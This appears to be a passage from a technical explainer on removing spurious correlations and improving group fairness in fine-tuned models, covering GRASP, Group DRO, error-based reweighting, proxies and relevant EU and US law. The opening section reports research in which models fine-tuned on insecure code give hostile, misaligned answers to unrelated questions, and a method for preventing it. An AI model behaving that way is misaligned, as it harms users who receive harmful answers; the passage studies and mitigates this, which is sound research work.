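When a language model learns a new task from a narrow set of texts, it may also pick up a tone or attitude that the texts share. For instance, models trained to write insecure code can start giving hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a shortcut and try to prevent it without using errors or group labels.

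Their method, GRASP, works with LoRA, a common technique that learns a small update ΔW for each of many weight matrices in the model:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
2. For each matrix, find the strongest single pattern in ΔW, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u (the top singular vectors).
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the start, removing that pattern from every gradient G:

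$$G \leftarrow G - (u^{\top} G\, v)\; u v^{\top}$$

The model keeps what it had already learned along this pattern, but the new training can't strengthen it. The pattern provably approximates the shortcut if three conditions hold: the shortcut pushes the model in the same direction on every example, the task's push is spread over many directions, and the shortcut's push is much stronger than the task's.

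| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary | Unwanted behaviour, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insecure code | 59.1% of answers misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| bad medical advice | 2.5% of answers misaligned | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| right-leaning financial advice | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

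The 59.1% includes incoherent answers, and excluding them lowers it to 4.0%. In the third experiment, the model had a 0.336 probability of giving a right-leaning answer before any fine-tuning, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the drift.

For the insecure code, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried finding the direction from answers that a second model had labeled aligned or misaligned. After two epochs, 9.8% of answers were still misaligned with this method, compared with none for GRASP. Labels gave no advantage here, but the test covered only one model and one way of using them.

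GRASP has the same weakness as a first model that learns the easiest feature. If the strongest pattern in the update belongs to the task, GRASP will hinder learning of the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern and deciding whether to remove it, which again requires someone to know what the task is. Their experiments didn't measure accuracy for groups of people, so they don't show whether GRASP would narrow an accuracy gap between male and female surgeons.

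### What group labels cannot do

Group DRO protects only the groups in its objective. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 5% for group A, 20% for group B and 10% for group C, and nobody has recorded who belongs to C. A model with error rates of 12% for A, 12% for B and 30% for C would score better under Group DRO, because the highest error among the recorded groups falls from 20% to 12%. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any set of groups contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training was already the best choice for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution to Group DRO is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. The proof doesn't imply that omitting a group always harms it.

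They also tested partial labels. On CheXpert, they revealed only race or only gender and measured accuracy on the combinations of the two. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 70% either way, and class balancing alone reached 71%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, they revealed one of the identities that comments mention and tested on all of them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 63% and 67%, depending on the identity revealed, compared with 48% for ordinary training. AFR's fell to 38%, so choosing settings to protect one group lowered accuracy on another below its level under ordinary training.

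Labeling more attributes soon becomes impractical. *Bias in Bios* has 28 occupations. With two genders, five racial categories and three age bands, there would be 840 groups. Labeling 50 people in each group would mean labeling 42,000 people, and many groups would have fewer than 50 members.

Group labels can use the wrong categories for the purpose. Orgad and Belinkov took gender from the pronouns in each biography, so they had two genders, and their only racial comparison was between two dialects. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* cites Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis systems, which recorded skin type instead of race because racial categories change with time and place. For a system that detects toxic comments, dialect may matter more than the writer's race.

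### What error-based methods cannot do

Reweighting by errors is meant to improve accuracy for everyone, and its objective includes no fairness measure. This is a problem when the desired measure conflicts with accuracy. In the thousand biographies, a perfect classifier has no TPR gap, but it classifies 10% of the women and 90% of the men as surgeons. Making those percentages equal would require wrong answers for at least 400 of the 1,000 people, whatever the common percentage was. No error set would lead a model to that result, which requires group labels and a decision to accept those errors.

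FairBatch does let the user choose between measures. Its three versions target equal rates of a given prediction, equal true positive rates, or equal rates of both true and false positives. Orgad and Belinkov found very little difference between the three on tweets. One reason may be that the test set had equal shares of happy and sad tweets for both dialects, so the measures conflict much less than they do in the biographies.

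Bias in the task labels is a more fundamental problem. Suppose a company trains a model on past hiring decisions, and managers often rejected qualified women. A model that learns to reject these women agrees with the records, so they never enter the error set. If the model recommends one of them, the recommendation counts as an error, and reweighting then pushes the model towards rejecting her.

Group DRO also measures its losses against the recorded decisions, so group labels alone don't solve this. They would at least show that the company hired women less often than men. Checking whether those decisions were wrong requires other evidence, such as a fresh review of the applications.

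### Between full labels and none

When the relevant attribute is known, much less than a label for every person is often enough. DAFair, Iskander and colleagues' method, did better than BLIND using only a few pairs of sentences describing the two genders.

For images, text can instead describe the task. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It encodes phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", removes those directions from the image vectors, and trains a first classifier on what is left. This reverses INLP by removing the task information and leaving the shortcut. With less information about the bird, the classifier must rely more on the background, so its mistakes show more clearly which images have misleading backgrounds.

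On Waterbirds, these mistakes included 80.4% of the worst group, and 44.3% of the flagged images belonged to that group. With the same CLIP network, the figures for Just Train Twice were 78.6% and 24.1%. The method needs good class names, and a name can itself be related to the shortcut. The vector for "waterbird" may well encode some information about water. If so, removing that vector would weaken the signal the first classifier is supposed to find.

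A developer can also guess people's groups from other data, but wrong guesses can hide a large gap between groups. The thousand biographies include 450 male and 50 female surgeons. If a proxy guessed gender correctly 80% of the time, with random errors, it would label 130 surgeons as women, of whom 90 would be men. The pronoun model recognizes all the male surgeons and none of the female ones, so its true TPR gap is 100 points. Under the proxy's labels, it would appear to recognize 69% of the women and 97% of the men, a gap of only 28 points. To address this problem, some methods in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* apply fairness constraints only where the proxy is confident.

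Another option in that survey is to let a trusted third party hold the demographic records. The developer sends it the model's predictions and receives the gaps between groups without seeing anyone's race or gender. This only works if enough people give the third party their data, and it adds legal costs and a second place where the data could leak.

### When the law allows group labels

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and some research with a basis in law. Gender and age aren't on the list, but collecting them still requires a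 legal basis, as with any personal data.

Guessing a sensitive attribute may still fall under the prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can cover data that reveal such an attribute indirectly, so using a proxy for ethnic origin could raise the same legal question as asking people for it.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment and credit scoring, process these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once the bias is corrected. If an error-based method could correct a bias just as well without sensitive data, it would be harder for a developer to argue that collecting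 them was necessary.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and delaying the rules for high-risk ones. Anyone planning to rely on Article 10(5) should check its current wording and dates.

In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The rule has exceptions, though *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* cites credit as a case where demographic information is completely unavailable. Lenders have to request race, ethnicity and sex for applications to buy or refinance a main home, so that regulators can look for discrimination. They may also ask for this kind of information for a self-test of their compliance. Having the labels doesn't entitle a lender to use them in credit decisions, so using them to check a model is less risky legally than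 using them to train one.

Even where the law allows asking people which group they belong to, they may decline to answer. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so a sample of volunteers can misstate the gap between groups.

### Choosing a method by the labels available

A class-balanced model is a sensible baseline in every case below, because it needs no group labels and sometimes does most of the work.

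| Labels available | What to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None, and nobody knows what the bias might be | Compare the class-balanced model with MARLA or AFR. Read a sample of the errors before raising their weight, and reject large losses of accuracy. | Without group labels, an improvement and a new gap can look the same. |
| None, but the attribute is known | For text, try scrubbing or DAFair. For images, try class names with CLIP. | Other attributes stay unprotected, and some clues to the known one will remain. |
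| About 50 people in each group | Keep them all for checking the finished model. Intervene only if the check finds a gap. | The sample can reveal only large gaps. |
| A few hundred people in each group | Use one part to choose settings or refit the last layer with DFR, and keep the other for the final check. | Combinations of attributes may still have too few people. |
| All the training data | Start with group balancing or DFR on held-out data, then try Group DRO with strong regularization. | Groups that nobody recorded may do worse. |
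| Any number, but a particular fairness measure is required | Use a method that targets that measure, such as FairBatch, and report accuracy for each group as well. | Meeting one measure can make another worse. |
| Any number, but the task labels may be biased | Have people review the recorded decisions before training. | Every method in this table treats those decisions as correct. |
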